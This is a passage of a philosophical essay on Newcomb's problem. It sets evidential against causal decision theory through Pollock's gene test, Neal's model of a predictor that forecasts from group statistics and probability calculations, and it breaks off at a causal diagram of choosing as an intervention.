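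On their view, a contestant who took one box and won the million would have won only $1,000 by taking both. She would have chosen differently only if her earlier psychology had been different, and Cassandra would have noticed that difference. Philosophers call such a conditional backtracking, because it supposes a change in the present and infers a change in the past. Lewis, for one, rejected their conclusion about the contestant. His standard reading keeps the past fixed, so she would have won $1,001,000.

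A two-boxer can accept the common cause and still take both boxes, since that cause doesn't let the choice influence the contents. The golf analogy doesn't show otherwise. The injured golfer plans to stop her swing short before she strikes the ball, and the plan spoils the stroke. If she first thought of her shoulder while the ball was in the air, she could stop without affecting the shot. Viger and colleagues concede that by the time a contestant chooses, she can no longer influence the predictor. They reply that there would already have been signs of any last-minute change of heart for Cassandra to read at the interview.

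That reply assumes that Cassandra read the signs, but she didn't do so with the philosophy student. She learned what the student studies and made the same prediction she would have made for any other philosophy student. Even if this student had been a committed one-boxer for years, with beliefs and desires that fitted the commitment perfectly, and had followed through on stage, the box would still have been empty. Even on a backtracking reading of the conditional, the student would get the million only if her degree had been different, and she knows what her degree is.

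Viger and colleagues describe a case in which a contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend, whom Cassandra has never interviewed, plays in her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, because her way of deciding had no influence on the prediction. By that standard, the philosophy student should too, since her way of deciding didn't influence the prediction either. The coherence argument may still apply to a predictor who examines a contestant's thinking closely, but it leads to the wrong choice for the student, who is the only two-boxer in their story.

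They offer another case, in which the million is certainly in the opaque box, but opening the other box releases a trapdoor 99 per cent of the time and the million falls through. They suspect that few two-boxers would open the other box for the thousand. But CDT also advises against opening it, because here doing so would cause the loss.

### Pollock's gene test

The student learned the basis of the prediction by chance, whereas the philosopher John Pollock imagined a chooser who can learn it by taking a test. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), he argued that the usual arguments for taking one box and for taking both are incomplete, and that asking how the predictor works leads to a better argument, which supports a form of CDT.

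As Neal recounts it, Pollock's predictor has no magical powers and must rely on some objective property that correlates with how people choose. The chooser discovers that this property is a gene with two variants. The predictor puts the million in the box for people with the "one box" variant and nothing for people with the "two box" variant. The chooser can take a genetic test to find out which variant she has. The test is free in one version of the story and costs $500 in another.

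Pollock first considers what she should do after taking the test. If she has the "one box" variant, the opaque box contains the million and taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000. If she has the "two box" variant, the opaque box is empty and taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. He regards two-boxing as uncontroversial in either case. This follows from the result about groups, because the variants are two groups with p = 1 and p = 0, so d = 0 whichever she has. He then argues that if she should take both boxes on learning either result, she should take both without learning it, so the $500 would be wasted.

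The inference from the tested chooser to the untested one relies on the sure-thing principle. Neal quotes the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who say that someone who prefers x to y given any possible state of the world should prefer x to y when she does not know the state.

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, rejects this step. In the passage that Neal quotes, he says that the chooser faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, so a different act can be rational afterwards. Ahmed says it would "beg the question against EDT" to insist that this change makes no practical difference unless she also learns something about what her act would cause.

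The student who thought studying was wasted effort, whether she would pass or fail, shows that Ahmed has a point about the form of the argument. Everyone has to restrict the sure-thing principle to states that are suitably independent of the act. Pollock can say that studying affects the result, while taking one box cannot affect a gene. But this restricts the principle to causally independent states, which is the restriction a two-boxer wants. A follower of EDT would also require the states to be probabilistically independent of the act.

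Pollock's chooser may not face a Newcomb problem even before anybody offers her a test, if she knows that she is reasoning well. Pollock supposes at first that the gene affects only the intuitions people have before they think the matter through. If the two variants are equally common, he says, a rational chooser who takes both boxes will receive $501,000 on average. That is halfway between $1,001,000 and $1,000, so it implies an even chance of the million. In a valid Newcomb problem with R = 0.9, she would have one chance in ten and would expect $101,000. Neal objects that if rational two-boxers do not expect to end up with only the thousand, the scenario is not a Newcomb problem.

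Pollock later acknowledged the difficulty and considered a property that also predicts what people do after careful deliberation. He suggested that such a property might force a person to take one box, so that she would not really be choosing. Neal finds this strange, because if some property determines her choice, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it, and the old debate about free will has no special bearing here.

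### Paying for a result that makes no difference

Neal answers Ahmed with a medical case that has the same structure. He thinks a follower of EDT would pay for the test in that case and then do the same thing whatever it showed, which he considers clearly irrational. He finds the same reasoning persuasive for Newcomb's problem, where the chooser will take both boxes whichever variant she has, so she may as well take both now and keep the $500.

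He adds that very few people can have this opportunity, and that it must come after the prediction, because otherwise it would undermine the data showing that the predictor is accurate. People who learned that they had the "one box" variant would take both boxes under either rule, and the predictor would be wrong about them.

Whether EDT recommends paying for the test depends on how sure the chooser already is that she would take one box untested. With R = 0.9, she values taking one box untested at $900,000. Suppose that her willingness to take the test is no evidence about her gene. If she is evenly undecided, her probability for the million is 0.5, so she values taking a free test and then both boxes at $501,000. EDT recommends that she refuse the test, and even that she give up almost $399,000 to avoid hearing the result. If she is instead 99.99 per cent sure that she would take one box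 untested, her probability for the million is 0.89992. Paying for the test and then taking both boxes is then worth 899,920 + 1,000 − 500 = $900,420, so EDT recommends it. At this accuracy, she has to be more than about 99.94 per cent sure before the $500 is worth paying.

Neal's complaint therefore applies to a follower of EDT who is nearly certain to take one box. An undecided follower would pay a large sum to remain ignorant, which looks at least as odd. Ahmed can accept both results. On his view, what matters is whether she knows her variant when she acts, not which variant she has, because that knowledge determines whether her act is a sign of anything. Many people will find this hard to believe, but the argument about the $500 does not show that EDT contradicts itself. Neal says that this line of reasoning has not persuaded Ahmed or many other one-boxers.

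He suspects that stories about a single gene are partly to blame, because people rightly doubt them. His alternative is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else, and where a predictor has an accuracy of 0.8. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library loans, bowling scores or restaurant habits. A resident who knows she is Norwegian does not know whether the predictor used that fact, or which way Norwegians tend to choose, so she can still learn something about the box from her own choice. She would be in the position of Pollock's tested chooser only if someone told her which facts about her the predictor used and what it predicts for people who share them.

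## Prediction from group statistics

The town of Norwegians and Italians is an informal sketch of a predictor. Neal also describes this predictor in full, to answer Bermúdez's challenge to produce a realistic case. The predictor sorts people into groups and relies on statistics about how each group tends to choose. It needs no theory of how anyone deliberates, and Neal thinks someone with "ample funds and flexible ethical principles" could build it with today's methods.

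### Groups that choose differently

In one example, Neal sorts people into 16 groups by four yes-or-no facts: whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 centimetres, and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. None of these facts has to cause anyone's choice. Height probably has little influence on it, but shorter people are more often women, and women may choose differently from men on average. Narrow groups allow better predictions than broad ones, because a broad group will usually contain plenty of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

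Neal expects groups to take one box at different rates because they differ in nearly everything else. It would be a coincidence, for example, if philosophy students were exactly as fond of popcorn, or as good at backgammon, as the rest of the population. A small difference is enough for prediction. If two groups of equal size take one box at rates of 49 and 51 per cent, a predictor can forecast "both" for everyone in the first group and "one box" for everyone in the second. It will correctly predict 51 per cent of one-boxers and 51 per cent of two-boxers, which is above the threshold of 50.05 per cent.

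An experiment with real money suggests that some obvious ways of grouping people may be of little use for predicting their choices. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people online a box holding either $3 or nothing, with or without a guaranteed extra dollar, and told them, falsely, that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Between 41 and 45 per cent took only the box. Among the 401 people told about the AI prediction in the first two studies, neither sociodemographic traits nor beliefs about free will were associated with the choice. People who knew more about AI, or were more willing to take risks, took only the box more often.

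These analyses were exploratory, and a sample of that size could easily miss a difference of five percentage points between two halves of the population, which would allow an accuracy of about 0.525. So the result does not refute Neal, but a predictor that used only census data might be limited to a low R.

Polls show larger differences among people who have already thought about the puzzle. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31 per cent of 1,071 academic philosophers favoured one box and 39 per cent favoured two, compared with 21 and 73 per cent of 48 decision theorists. Among those who took a side, about 22 per cent of the decision theorists and 46 per cent of the other philosophers favoured one box. If people chose as they answered, a predictor facing equal numbers from each group could reach an accuracy of about 0.62.

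### Making the predictor equally good at both

Let w be the fraction of the population that belongs to a group, q the fraction of that group who would take one box, and p the probability that the predictor forecasts one box for a member of the group. With groups numbered 1, 2 and so on, the predictor's accuracy among one-boxers (R₁) and among two-boxers (R₂) is

R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

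R₁ is the share of the whole population who would take one box and are predicted to do so, divided by the share who would take one box. R₂ is the same ratio for two-boxers. The predictor cannot change w or q, but it can choose the values of p, and it must choose them so that R₁ and R₂ are equal.

Neal works through a case with two groups, where w is 0.8 and 0.2 and q is 0.05 and 0.55. In a population of 10,000 that comes to:

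| | Would take one box | Would take both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Smaller group | 1,100 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Everyone | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

The predictor can forecast the majority choice in each group, which is "both" for the larger and "one box" for the smaller. It is then right about 1,100 of the 1,500 one-boxers, or 0.733, and 7,600 of the 8,500 two-boxers, or 0.894. To make these accuracies equal, it can forecast "one box" for some randomly chosen members of the larger group. It will then be right about a few more one-boxers but wrong about a larger number of additional two-boxers. The accuracies are equal when p is 0.139 for the larger group and 1 for the smaller. The predictor is then right about roughly 1,155 one-boxers and 6,547 two-boxers, so R = 0.770 for both. No other choice of p gives a higher accuracy that is the same for one-boxers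 and two-boxers.

Equal accuracies make the problem easier to state, but they make the predictor less accurate overall. Under the majority policy it was right about 87 per cent of people, and now it is right about only 77 per cent, which is worse than if it had forecast "both" for everyone. The evidential difference also falls, from 0.63 to 0.54, so a choice provides weaker evidence.

Equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers can also require forecasts that look perverse. Suppose that 100 people in every 1,000 belong to a group in which 40 per cent take one box, and that the other 900 all take both. The highest equal accuracy is about 0.94. To reach it, the predictor forecasts one box for 94 per cent of the small group, although most of its members take both. The predictor correctly predicts about 94 per cent of the one-boxers, because they are all in that group. It also fills the box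 for about 56 of the 960 two-boxers, so it correctly predicts about 94 per cent of them too.

With three or more groups, several policies may give the same accuracy. Neal takes groups that make up 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of the population, with one-boxing rates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The predictor reaches the highest equal accuracy, 0.707, by forecasting one box always for the first group, never for the second, and 63.3 per cent of the time for the third. For an accuracy of 0.6, it can forecast one box for the first group with any probability, if it adjusts the probabilities for the other two groups to match. That probability can even be zero, which leaves the opaque box empty for everyone in the first group, although 80 per cent of them take one box.

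### Finding out how each group chooses

The predictor can easily estimate the sizes of the groups by sampling people the way it will later select choosers and counting how many belong to each group. The one-boxing rates are harder to estimate. Neal thinks asking people what they would do in an imaginary Newcomb problem would be no use, because they often behave differently when the situation is real. The predictor has to put them in what they believe is a real Newcomb problem, and as it cannot yet predict anybody, it has to lie about its record. He suggests bribing people to pose as earlier participants and testify that it predicted them correctly.

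The predictor must then check whether it can achieve the accuracy it falsely announced. People who hear that its accuracy is 0.9 may choose differently from people who hear 0.6, so the measured rates hold only for the announced figure. If the predictor announces 0.8 and the measured rates allow no more than 0.7, it must start again with new people and a lower figure. It repeats this until the measured rates allow the accuracy it announced. It can then run genuine Newcomb problems, although the first few choosers may still need false evidence because there is no real record to show them. Later choosers can have good evidence for the stated accuracy.

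Neal admits that the search might fail. People told that the accuracy is 0.7 might choose in a way that allows only 0.65, people told 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on until the predictor is no better than chance. He considers this unlikely because, although a weaker predictor may lead more people to take both boxes, he sees little reason why it should make them harder to predict. The two equations support his view, since they allow a predictor to do better than chance even when one-boxers are very rare. If two groups of equal size take one box at rates of 5 and 1 per cent, an accuracy of 0.63 is still possible.

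A chooser who knows that the predictor began by faking its record has reason to doubt the figure she hears. Neal says that the predictor might have to offer some guarantee of authenticity, but he does not say what kind would be enough. Testimony from earlier players presumably would not suffice, since the predictor used to bribe them.

Shafir and Tversky carried out a small version of the deception in 1992. After 40 people had played several dozen rounds of other games on a computer, Shafir and Tversky told them in a message that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. They claimed that 92 per cent of those who took one box had found the larger prize, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both. There was no such program. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on earlier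 answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal points out that they tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it, so these figures are probably too high. He still finds it plausible that, with repeated sampling, they could have found a rule as accurate as they had claimed.

He does not count the experiment as a Newcomb problem, mainly because so little was at stake. Participants earned about $6 on average for a session of about 40 minutes, and the boxes were worth roughly a dollar, so they had little reason to think for long or to question the claims about the program.

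Naito and Shirado's results raise a similar doubt about using small prizes to estimate q. They gave participants no information about the AI's accuracy, and participants in their second study guessed that it was about 62 per cent. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the accuracy is above two-thirds. One-boxers and two-boxers made similar guesses, so EDT's calculation explains little of why their choices differed. People may choose differently when the transparent box holds $1,000 and they have time to think. The predictor would therefore need to use the full prizes when it estimates q, which makes the deception expensive.

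There can also be too many groups. Twenty yes-or-no facts define more than a million, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to estimate the rate in each by counting. Neal suggests a statistical model with 231 parameters, which assumes that the facts and the choice are related only in pairs. Because that assumption will not be exactly true, he would use the model only to sort people into a few bands by their estimated chance of one-boxing, such as below 0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.2. The predictor would then count how many people in each band of a fresh sample take one box, which would give a sound estimate for the band even if the model was wrong.

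### A chooser who does not know her group

This gives the predictor an accuracy of R for people in general. The knowledge condition requires more, and it fails if the chooser knows both her group and its p. Suppose instead she knows every w, q and p but not which group she belongs to. This could easily happen if the predictor classifies people by brain volume or gene variants.

Her probability of being in a given group is then w, the group's share of the population. Within a group, the predictor's random device has no connection with her deliberations, so the probability that it forecasts one box and that she takes one box is p × q. Averaging over the groups gives

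P(correct | one box and B)
= P(forecast of one box, and she takes one box | B) / P(she takes one box | B)
= Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ
= R

The last line follows because the predictor chose p to make this ratio equal R. The same steps with 1 − p and 1 − q give R for two-boxing, so the knowledge condition holds exactly.

In the earlier figures, the smaller group is a fifth of the population but contains 1,100 of the 1,500 one-boxers. If the chooser takes one box, her probability of being in that group rises from 0.2 to 0.733. The predictor fills the box for everyone in the smaller group and for 13.9 per cent of the larger one, so her probability for the million is 0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770. If she takes both boxes, her probability of being in the smaller group drops to 0.106 and her probability for the million to 0.230. Her choice is evidence about which group she is in, and her group determines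 how likely the box is to be full. The same is true of Pollock's chooser before she takes the gene test, provided that the gene is correlated with people's final decisions.

She may also be unsure of the sizes, the rates or the predictor's policy. Each possible set of values gives a probability of R that the prediction is correct given her choice, so that probability is still R however she weights the possibilities.

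### A chooser who knows her group but not how it chooses

People usually know their age, height and place of birth. Suppose half of a country's population comes from the north and half from the south. In one region nine people in ten take one box, and in the other only one in ten does. The predictor fills the opaque box for everyone from the region where most people take one box and for nobody from the other, so its accuracy is 0.9. The chooser knows all this and knows she is from the north, but she doesn't know in which region most people take one box.

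If she regards herself as a typical northerner, she is in the same position as the new philosophy student who had not heard her classmates' opinions. Her probability for the million is 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so the knowledge condition holds and d = 0.8. If she then learns that the north is the one-boxing region, she can be certain that the million is there whichever choice she makes, so d = 0. If she learns instead that it is the two-boxing region, she can be certain that the box is empty, and d is again 0.

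Between these extremes, she might have an opinion without being certain of it:

| Her probability that the north is the one-boxing region | P(million) if she takes one box | P(million) if she takes both | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.679 | 0.316 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.082 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

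The knowledge condition fails as soon as she thinks one region more likely than the other. With a credence of 0.8 in the north, the prediction is correct with probability 0.973 if she takes one box and only 0.692 if she takes both. But EDT and CDT continue to disagree until she is almost 99.99 per cent sure. At a credence of 0.99, she is nearly certain that the million is there, but EDT still recommends that she leave the $1,000, because taking it would be evidence that she was wrong about the north.

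We can put the general point in a formula. Let E stand for the chooser's average over everything she is unsure of, and let p and q be the values for her own group. If she regards herself as typical of that group, her probability for the million is E(pq)/E(q) if she takes one box and E(p(1 − q))/(1 − E(q)) if she takes both. Subtracting gives

d = [E(pq) − E(p)E(q)] / [E(q)(1 − E(q))]

The numerator is the covariance of p and q, which measures how much she expects them to rise and fall together. It is zero if she knows either p or q. For it to be positive, she must be unsure of both and expect the predictor to be more likely to forecast one box for a group that takes one box more often. The formula also covers a chooser who doesn't know her group, if we average over the groups. In the case with 10,000 people it gives 0.54, as before.

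### Groups of different sizes

In the example of north and south, the chooser knew the two rates and lacked only the labels. Neal considers someone who knows much less about the rates. She knows the sizes of the two groups and which one she belongs to. Her prior distribution makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for each group. She then learns that R = 0.7, which rules out many pairs of rates. For instance, no policy could achieve that value if the two groups chose in the same way. Her own choice then shifts her probabilities for the remaining pairs towards those with a high rate for her group if she takes one box, and a low rate if she takes both.

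Neal worked out the results by computer, using a million random pairs of rates for each case, which makes them accurate to about 0.001. Her probability that the prediction is correct turned out to be practically the same for both choices:

| Sizes of the groups | Correct, if she is in the larger | d | Correct, if she is in the smaller | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.40 |
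| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.45 | 0.660 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.717 | 0.43 | 0.631 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.41 | 0.620 | 0.24 |

If the groups are the same size, she should believe that the predictor is as accurate about her as about everybody else. If the sizes differ, she should trust it a little more than its record if she belongs to the larger group and less if she belongs to the smaller, since mistakes about a small group do little harm to the overall record. The average accuracy, weighted by group size, must still be 0.7. For groups of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.6 × 0.727 + 0.4 × 0.660 = 0.700. The larger group's probability therefore falls back towards 0.7 when that group contains almost everyone. Neal found the same pattern with three groups of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, where the probabilities were about 0.644, 0.677 and 0.736.

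The two rules still conflict under all of these departures from R. Even for a member of a group containing one person in twenty, d is 0.24, far above the threshold of 0.001.

Her prior opinions can cause a bigger problem. Neal repeated the calculation for people who start out thinking that some rates are more likely than others. In the worst case he reports, the chooser belongs to a group that makes up a fifth of the population. At first she expects a one-boxing rate of about 0.4 in her own group and 0.28 in the larger one, and she thinks it fairly likely that the larger group contains hardly any one-boxers. She therefore expects the predictor to fill the box for people like her. Her probability that the prediction is correct is 0.769 if she takes one box but only 0.287 if she takes both.

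This is far from the advertised 0.7, and the knowledge condition fails. Yet her probability for the million is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both, so d is still 0.056. EDT values one box at $769,000 and both at $714,000. The two rules disagree in every case Neal reports for a chooser who knows her group but not its rate, although he had no need to look for the most damaging prior.

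### Why the equal groups come out exactly right

Neal proves in an appendix that the figure of 0.700 for equal groups follows from a symmetry in what the chooser believes, so it does not depend on the numbers he chose.

His Claim A covers any number of groups of equal size. It assumes that the chooser's prior for the rates is shift symmetric, meaning that it stays the same if each group takes the rate of the next and the last group takes the rate of the first. It also assumes that she spreads her probability evenly over the policies that would give the predictor its accuracy, if there are several, and that she knows nothing relevant except which group she is in. Her probability that the prediction is correct is then exactly R, whichever group she is in and whichever choice she makes.

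The proof relabels the groups. When the groups are equal in size, shifting all the rates and forecasting probabilities along together leaves the two equations for accuracy unchanged, so learning R rules out possibilities without disturbing the symmetry. A one-boxer in group 1 and a one-boxer in group 5 must therefore give the same probability to a correct prediction, because their situations differ only in the labels. Neal then applies this to a chooser who does not know her group. Her probability is R, and it is also an average of the probabilities she would have if she knew she was in group 1, in group 2, and so on. Since these are all the same, each must equal R. The same argument applies to two-boxers.

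Claim B allows groups of any known sizes but requires a different symmetry. The chooser's prior must not favour one-boxing or two-boxing, so replacing every rate q by 1 − q leaves it unchanged. She should then give a correct prediction the same probability for both choices, though this probability may differ from R. Neal proves this by replacing every q by 1 − q and every p by 1 − p. This swaps the equations for one-boxers and two-boxers, so any calculation about one choice also holds for the other. The near-identical results for the two choices in the table above are an example. A chooser who meets the conditions of Claim B is in much the same position as someone facing a slightly better or worse predictor.

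In Claim C the chooser does not know the group sizes either. If her beliefs about sizes and rates together are shift symmetric, her probability that the prediction is correct is again exactly R. The proof is the same as for Claim A, except that it also treats her belonging to a group as evidence that the group is large. Neal illustrates this with groups of 0.6 and 0.4 when she cannot tell which is which. If she knew that hers was the larger group, her probability would be 0.727, and if she knew it was the smaller, 0.660. Since 0.6 of the people belong to the larger group, she should believe that the prediction is correct with probability 0.6 × 0.727 + 0.4 × 0.660, which is again 0.700.

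In all three proofs, nothing she knows distinguishes one group, or one choice, from another. Real people's beliefs are rarely this symmetric. In the computed cases, however, moderate departures from symmetry change her probability only moderately.

### How much choosers know about groups

Neal thinks that people who have not set out to collect data have little idea how common one-boxing is in any particular group. His strongest evidence is Stalnaker's first guess that almost everyone would take both boxes, but in an earlier poll that Spencer cites, about 40 per cent of the philosophers who took a side were one-boxers. Neal also mentions Nozick's remark that people on each side thought the other half silly, and infers that they had not realized how many disagreed with them.

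Stalnaker's mistake shows that a trained philosopher can lack this knowledge. But he had a firm opinion that was wrong, which is not the kind of ignorance that Neal's calculations require. A chooser who is convinced that her group takes both boxes will expect an empty box whatever she chooses, and her value of d is the same whether or not she is right.

Stalnaker would have had to revise part of his opinion if he had known the predictor's record. If one person in ten took one box in every group, no policy of predicting from group membership could be more than 50% accurate for both choices. Someone who learned that the accuracy R was 0.9 for both one-boxers and two-boxers would therefore have to conclude that the one-boxers were concentrated in particular groups, though he might still feel sure that his own group was not among them. Stalnaker seems to have reached his view by assuming that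 others would find obvious what he found obvious. A chooser in Neal's set-up likewise treats her own choice as evidence about her group, but she has to remain open to the opposite conclusion if she finds herself choosing the other way.

For some groups, the rates of one-boxing and two-boxing are public. A decision theorist who hears that the predictor sorted people by profession can look up the poll in which 73 per cent of her colleagues favoured taking both boxes. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, which summarizes a collection by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, reports a very large majority for one box among readers of LessWrong, an online forum whose members regularly discuss the puzzle. People in these groups would know roughly what to expect in the opaque box.

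Even so, a poll only estimates the rate. The figure for decision theorists comes from 48 people who said what they would do, and chance alone could make it wrong by about six percentage points. With that much doubt about q, d could be almost 0.2 if she also has no idea how the predictor treats decision theorists. If she is fairly confident that it predicts two-boxing for them, d will be much smaller and could fall below 0.001. Whether the two rules disagree for her would depend on details she could hardly estimate.

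The predictor can avoid such cases by using groups that nobody has polled. Neal mentions people who have high blood pressure, play tennis and read the *Iliad* at school. He doubts that many of us have a clear idea how many such people there are, and we know even less about how they choose in Newcomb's problem. The predictor could also keep its groups secret, but Neal would like the chooser to know as much about the method as the problem allows. He suspects that vagueness itself tempts people to take one box. In Shafir and Tversky's other games, some players cooperated when they did not know what the other player had done, but would have refused if they had known, whichever move it was. Using an obscure group lets the predictor disclose its method without revealing its forecast. A chooser can know that she has been placed in such a group, and if she has no reason to think she differs from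 the other members, her own choice is still her best evidence of what they choose.

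## A chooser who thinks she is an exception

Almost everyone can name something that sets her apart from the rest of her group. In Neal's repaired version of Viger and colleagues' game show, the contestant has just started in philosophy after a career as a military intelligence officer. Cassandra may be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without being able to predict former intelligence officers. If one student in 200 is a former officer, Cassandra could be wrong about half of them, and those errors would make up only a quarter of her mistakes. The contestant can therefore accept Cassandra's record and still doubt that it applies to her.

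The effect of this doubt depends on how strong it is. Suppose, as before, that she thinks it equally likely that nine in ten philosophy students take one box and that nine in ten take both, and that Cassandra predicts the majority choice for all of them. Let t be her probability that she is typical of these students. If she is not typical, she thinks her years in the army make her equally likely to choose either way, whatever the other students do. Then

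P(correct | one box and B) = P(correct | both boxes and B) = 0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)

and d = 0.8t. If t is one half, the prediction is correct with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, so the knowledge condition fails. But d is still 0.4, and EDT still recommends one box by $399,000. The two rules agree only if t is at most 0.00125, which means that she must be almost 99.9 per cent sure she is not typical.

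### Typical of whom?

The student belongs to many classes besides philosophy students and former officers. She may be left-handed, or an eldest child. The predictor could have a different success rate in each class, and philosophers call the question of which rate to use for a single person the reference-class problem. The class of everyone who has ever faced the predictor provides plenty of data, but using it means ignoring most of what she knows. Narrowing the class until it contains only her leaves no data.

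EDT requires probabilities conditional on everything she knows, but she doesn't have to get them by counting people exactly like herself. She can start from Cassandra's general record and ask whether each further fact about herself is a reason to expect more or fewer mistakes. Being left-handed presumably isn't, but a career spent hiding her thoughts from questioners might be if Cassandra relies on an interview.

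Ahmed avoids the problem by stipulating that nothing a chooser knows relevantly distinguishes him from other choosers. He may still have private knowledge that has no bearing on the prediction. The stipulation is a reasonable way to define a puzzle, but it doesn't show that anyone with an ordinary memory could meet it. Bermúdez had asked for a case in which a rational person could.

### Traits the predictor does not use

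Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to the knowledge condition, and he uses a small model to test how much harm it does. The predictor sorts people into two groups, and the chooser knows which one she is in. She also knows whether she has some trait that the predictor doesn't use, such as getting a headache while deliberating. The trait is equally common in both groups.

This gives four kinds of people, each with its own rate of one-boxing. As in Neal's calculations for groups alone, she starts with every rate equally likely, independently for each kind, and then learns that R = 0.7. When the predictor's two groups are the same size, Neal's results are as follows:

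| Shares of people with and without the trait | Correct, if she is in the majority | d | Correct, if she is in the minority | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.662 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.735 | 0.47 | 0.562 | 0.12 |

The probabilities are the same for both choices, apart from small sampling errors. An evenly spread trait makes no difference, but someone in a 20 per cent minority should have much less confidence in the prediction than the record suggests. The predictor responds to the average rate in her group, and people like her make up only a fifth of it. If we leave aside what she learns from R, taking one box raises her estimate of the rate among people like her from 1/2 to 2/3. Her estimate for the whole group then rises only from 0.5 to 0.533. For someone in the 80 per cent majority, it would rise to 0.633.

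The knowledge condition clearly fails for the minority, but the two rules still conflict. At an accuracy of 0.562, EDT values taking one box at $562,000 and taking both at $439,000. For very small minorities in this model, d is a little under half the minority's share of the population. It would fall below 0.001 only if fewer than about one person in 500 shared her trait.

The model also assumes that the choices of people without the trait are no evidence about the choices of those who have it. That seems too pessimistic, because people who differ in one respect usually have much else in common. If she expects the two groups to choose somewhat alike, her own choice is also evidence about what the majority will choose.

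### Claim D

Neal's Claim D gives conditions under which a chooser with private knowledge should still think the prediction is correct with probability exactly R, whichever choice she makes. There may be any number of groups and private traits, and the traits may be more common in some groups than in others. The chooser knows her own group and trait, but not how common any group or trait is or how often each kind of person takes one box. Her beliefs must also be symmetric in the right way.

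The other assumptions and the proof are the same as for Neal's earlier claims. The symmetry is again shift symmetry, now applied to groups and traits together, so her prior may not single out any group or trait.

Few people could meet this requirement for a trait they know to be rare. Before taking account of her own past, the former officer would have to think that intelligence officers might just as well be the majority, and she knows they are not. But she could divide people by career. Suppose she distinguishes 200 careers that she believes are about equally common, and she knows equally little about how people from each one choose. Her own career is still rare, but so is everyone else's, so the symmetry can hold.

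If people with different careers chose in unrelated ways, their rates of choosing each option would average out to about one half in each of the predictor's groups, and the predictor could not reach an accuracy of 0.7. Its success is therefore evidence that people in the same group tend to choose alike despite their different careers. A chooser can resist this conclusion only if she thinks her own career affects her choice more than other people's careers affect theirs.

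Neal also considers cases where the symmetry is imperfect. If the chooser doesn't know how common her trait is but suspects that it is the rarer one, her probability that the prediction is correct falls only from 0.700 to 0.680. In another case, she also expects the predictor's groups to differ in size and two-boxing to be the more common choice. The probability then ranges from 0.641 to 0.736, depending on her group, trait and choice, but d stays between about 0.34 and 0.43.

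No formal model could include everything a person knows about herself. Neal imagines a chooser who was exposed to fringe religious beliefs as a child and thinks they changed how she reasons. Another chooser thinks of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and unusual, and doubts that a predictor who knows only her group could have foreseen it. She might then expect the million even if she takes both. However, many earlier two-boxers presumably also thought their arguments were new, and the record includes them.

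The predictor can make such doubts less reasonable by keeping its groups secret or by using narrow ones. If the student's group contained only philosophy students who used to be intelligence officers, her past would not make her an exception.

### Why a better record leaves less room for exceptions

Neal says that if a predictor is 90 per cent accurate, a chooser might suppose that she has an unusual characteristic, shared by less than a tenth of the population, that makes the predictor's record irrelevant to her. If the predictor is 99.99 per cent accurate, she would have to suppose that she belongs to a special 0.01 per cent.

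The exceptional class can in fact be twice as large as this, because someone who merely guesses is still right half the time. Suppose that a share s of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers have the trait, and that the predictor is right about half of them. Even if it never makes a mistake about anyone else, its accuracy is at most 1 − s/2. So s can be no more than 2(1 − R):

| Accuracy (R) | Largest share of people with whom the predictor could have no skill |
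|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.9999 | 0.02% |

More than half of all choosers could be exceptions at R = 0.7, but at most one in 5,000 could be at R = 0.9999. Anyone can describe herself in enough detail to belong to a class that small, so the limit alone doesn't show that a chooser is wrong to think she is an exception. But she needs a reason to think that the predictor's few mistakes are about people like her, when it has predicted almost everyone else correctly despite their peculiarities.

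### Choosing as an intervention

Some philosophers think there may be a case for setting the record aside even when the chooser has no evidence that she is unusual. Their argument uses the idea of an intervention, which Stern (2016) explains while discussing a firing squad in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals, and two executioners, X and Y, both fire. Someone who sees X fire can infer that the captain signalled and that Y fired too. But if somebody forces X's finger onto the trigger, for reasons unconnected with the court or the captain, X's shot is no evidence about Y. Forcing his finger is an intervention, an outside cause that fixes what X does and is independent of the causes that normally determine it.

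The same idea applies to the boxes. In this diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

```
Ordinary choice:   contents ← prediction ← state of mind → choice

Intervention:      contents ← prediction ← state of mind     choice ← intervention
```

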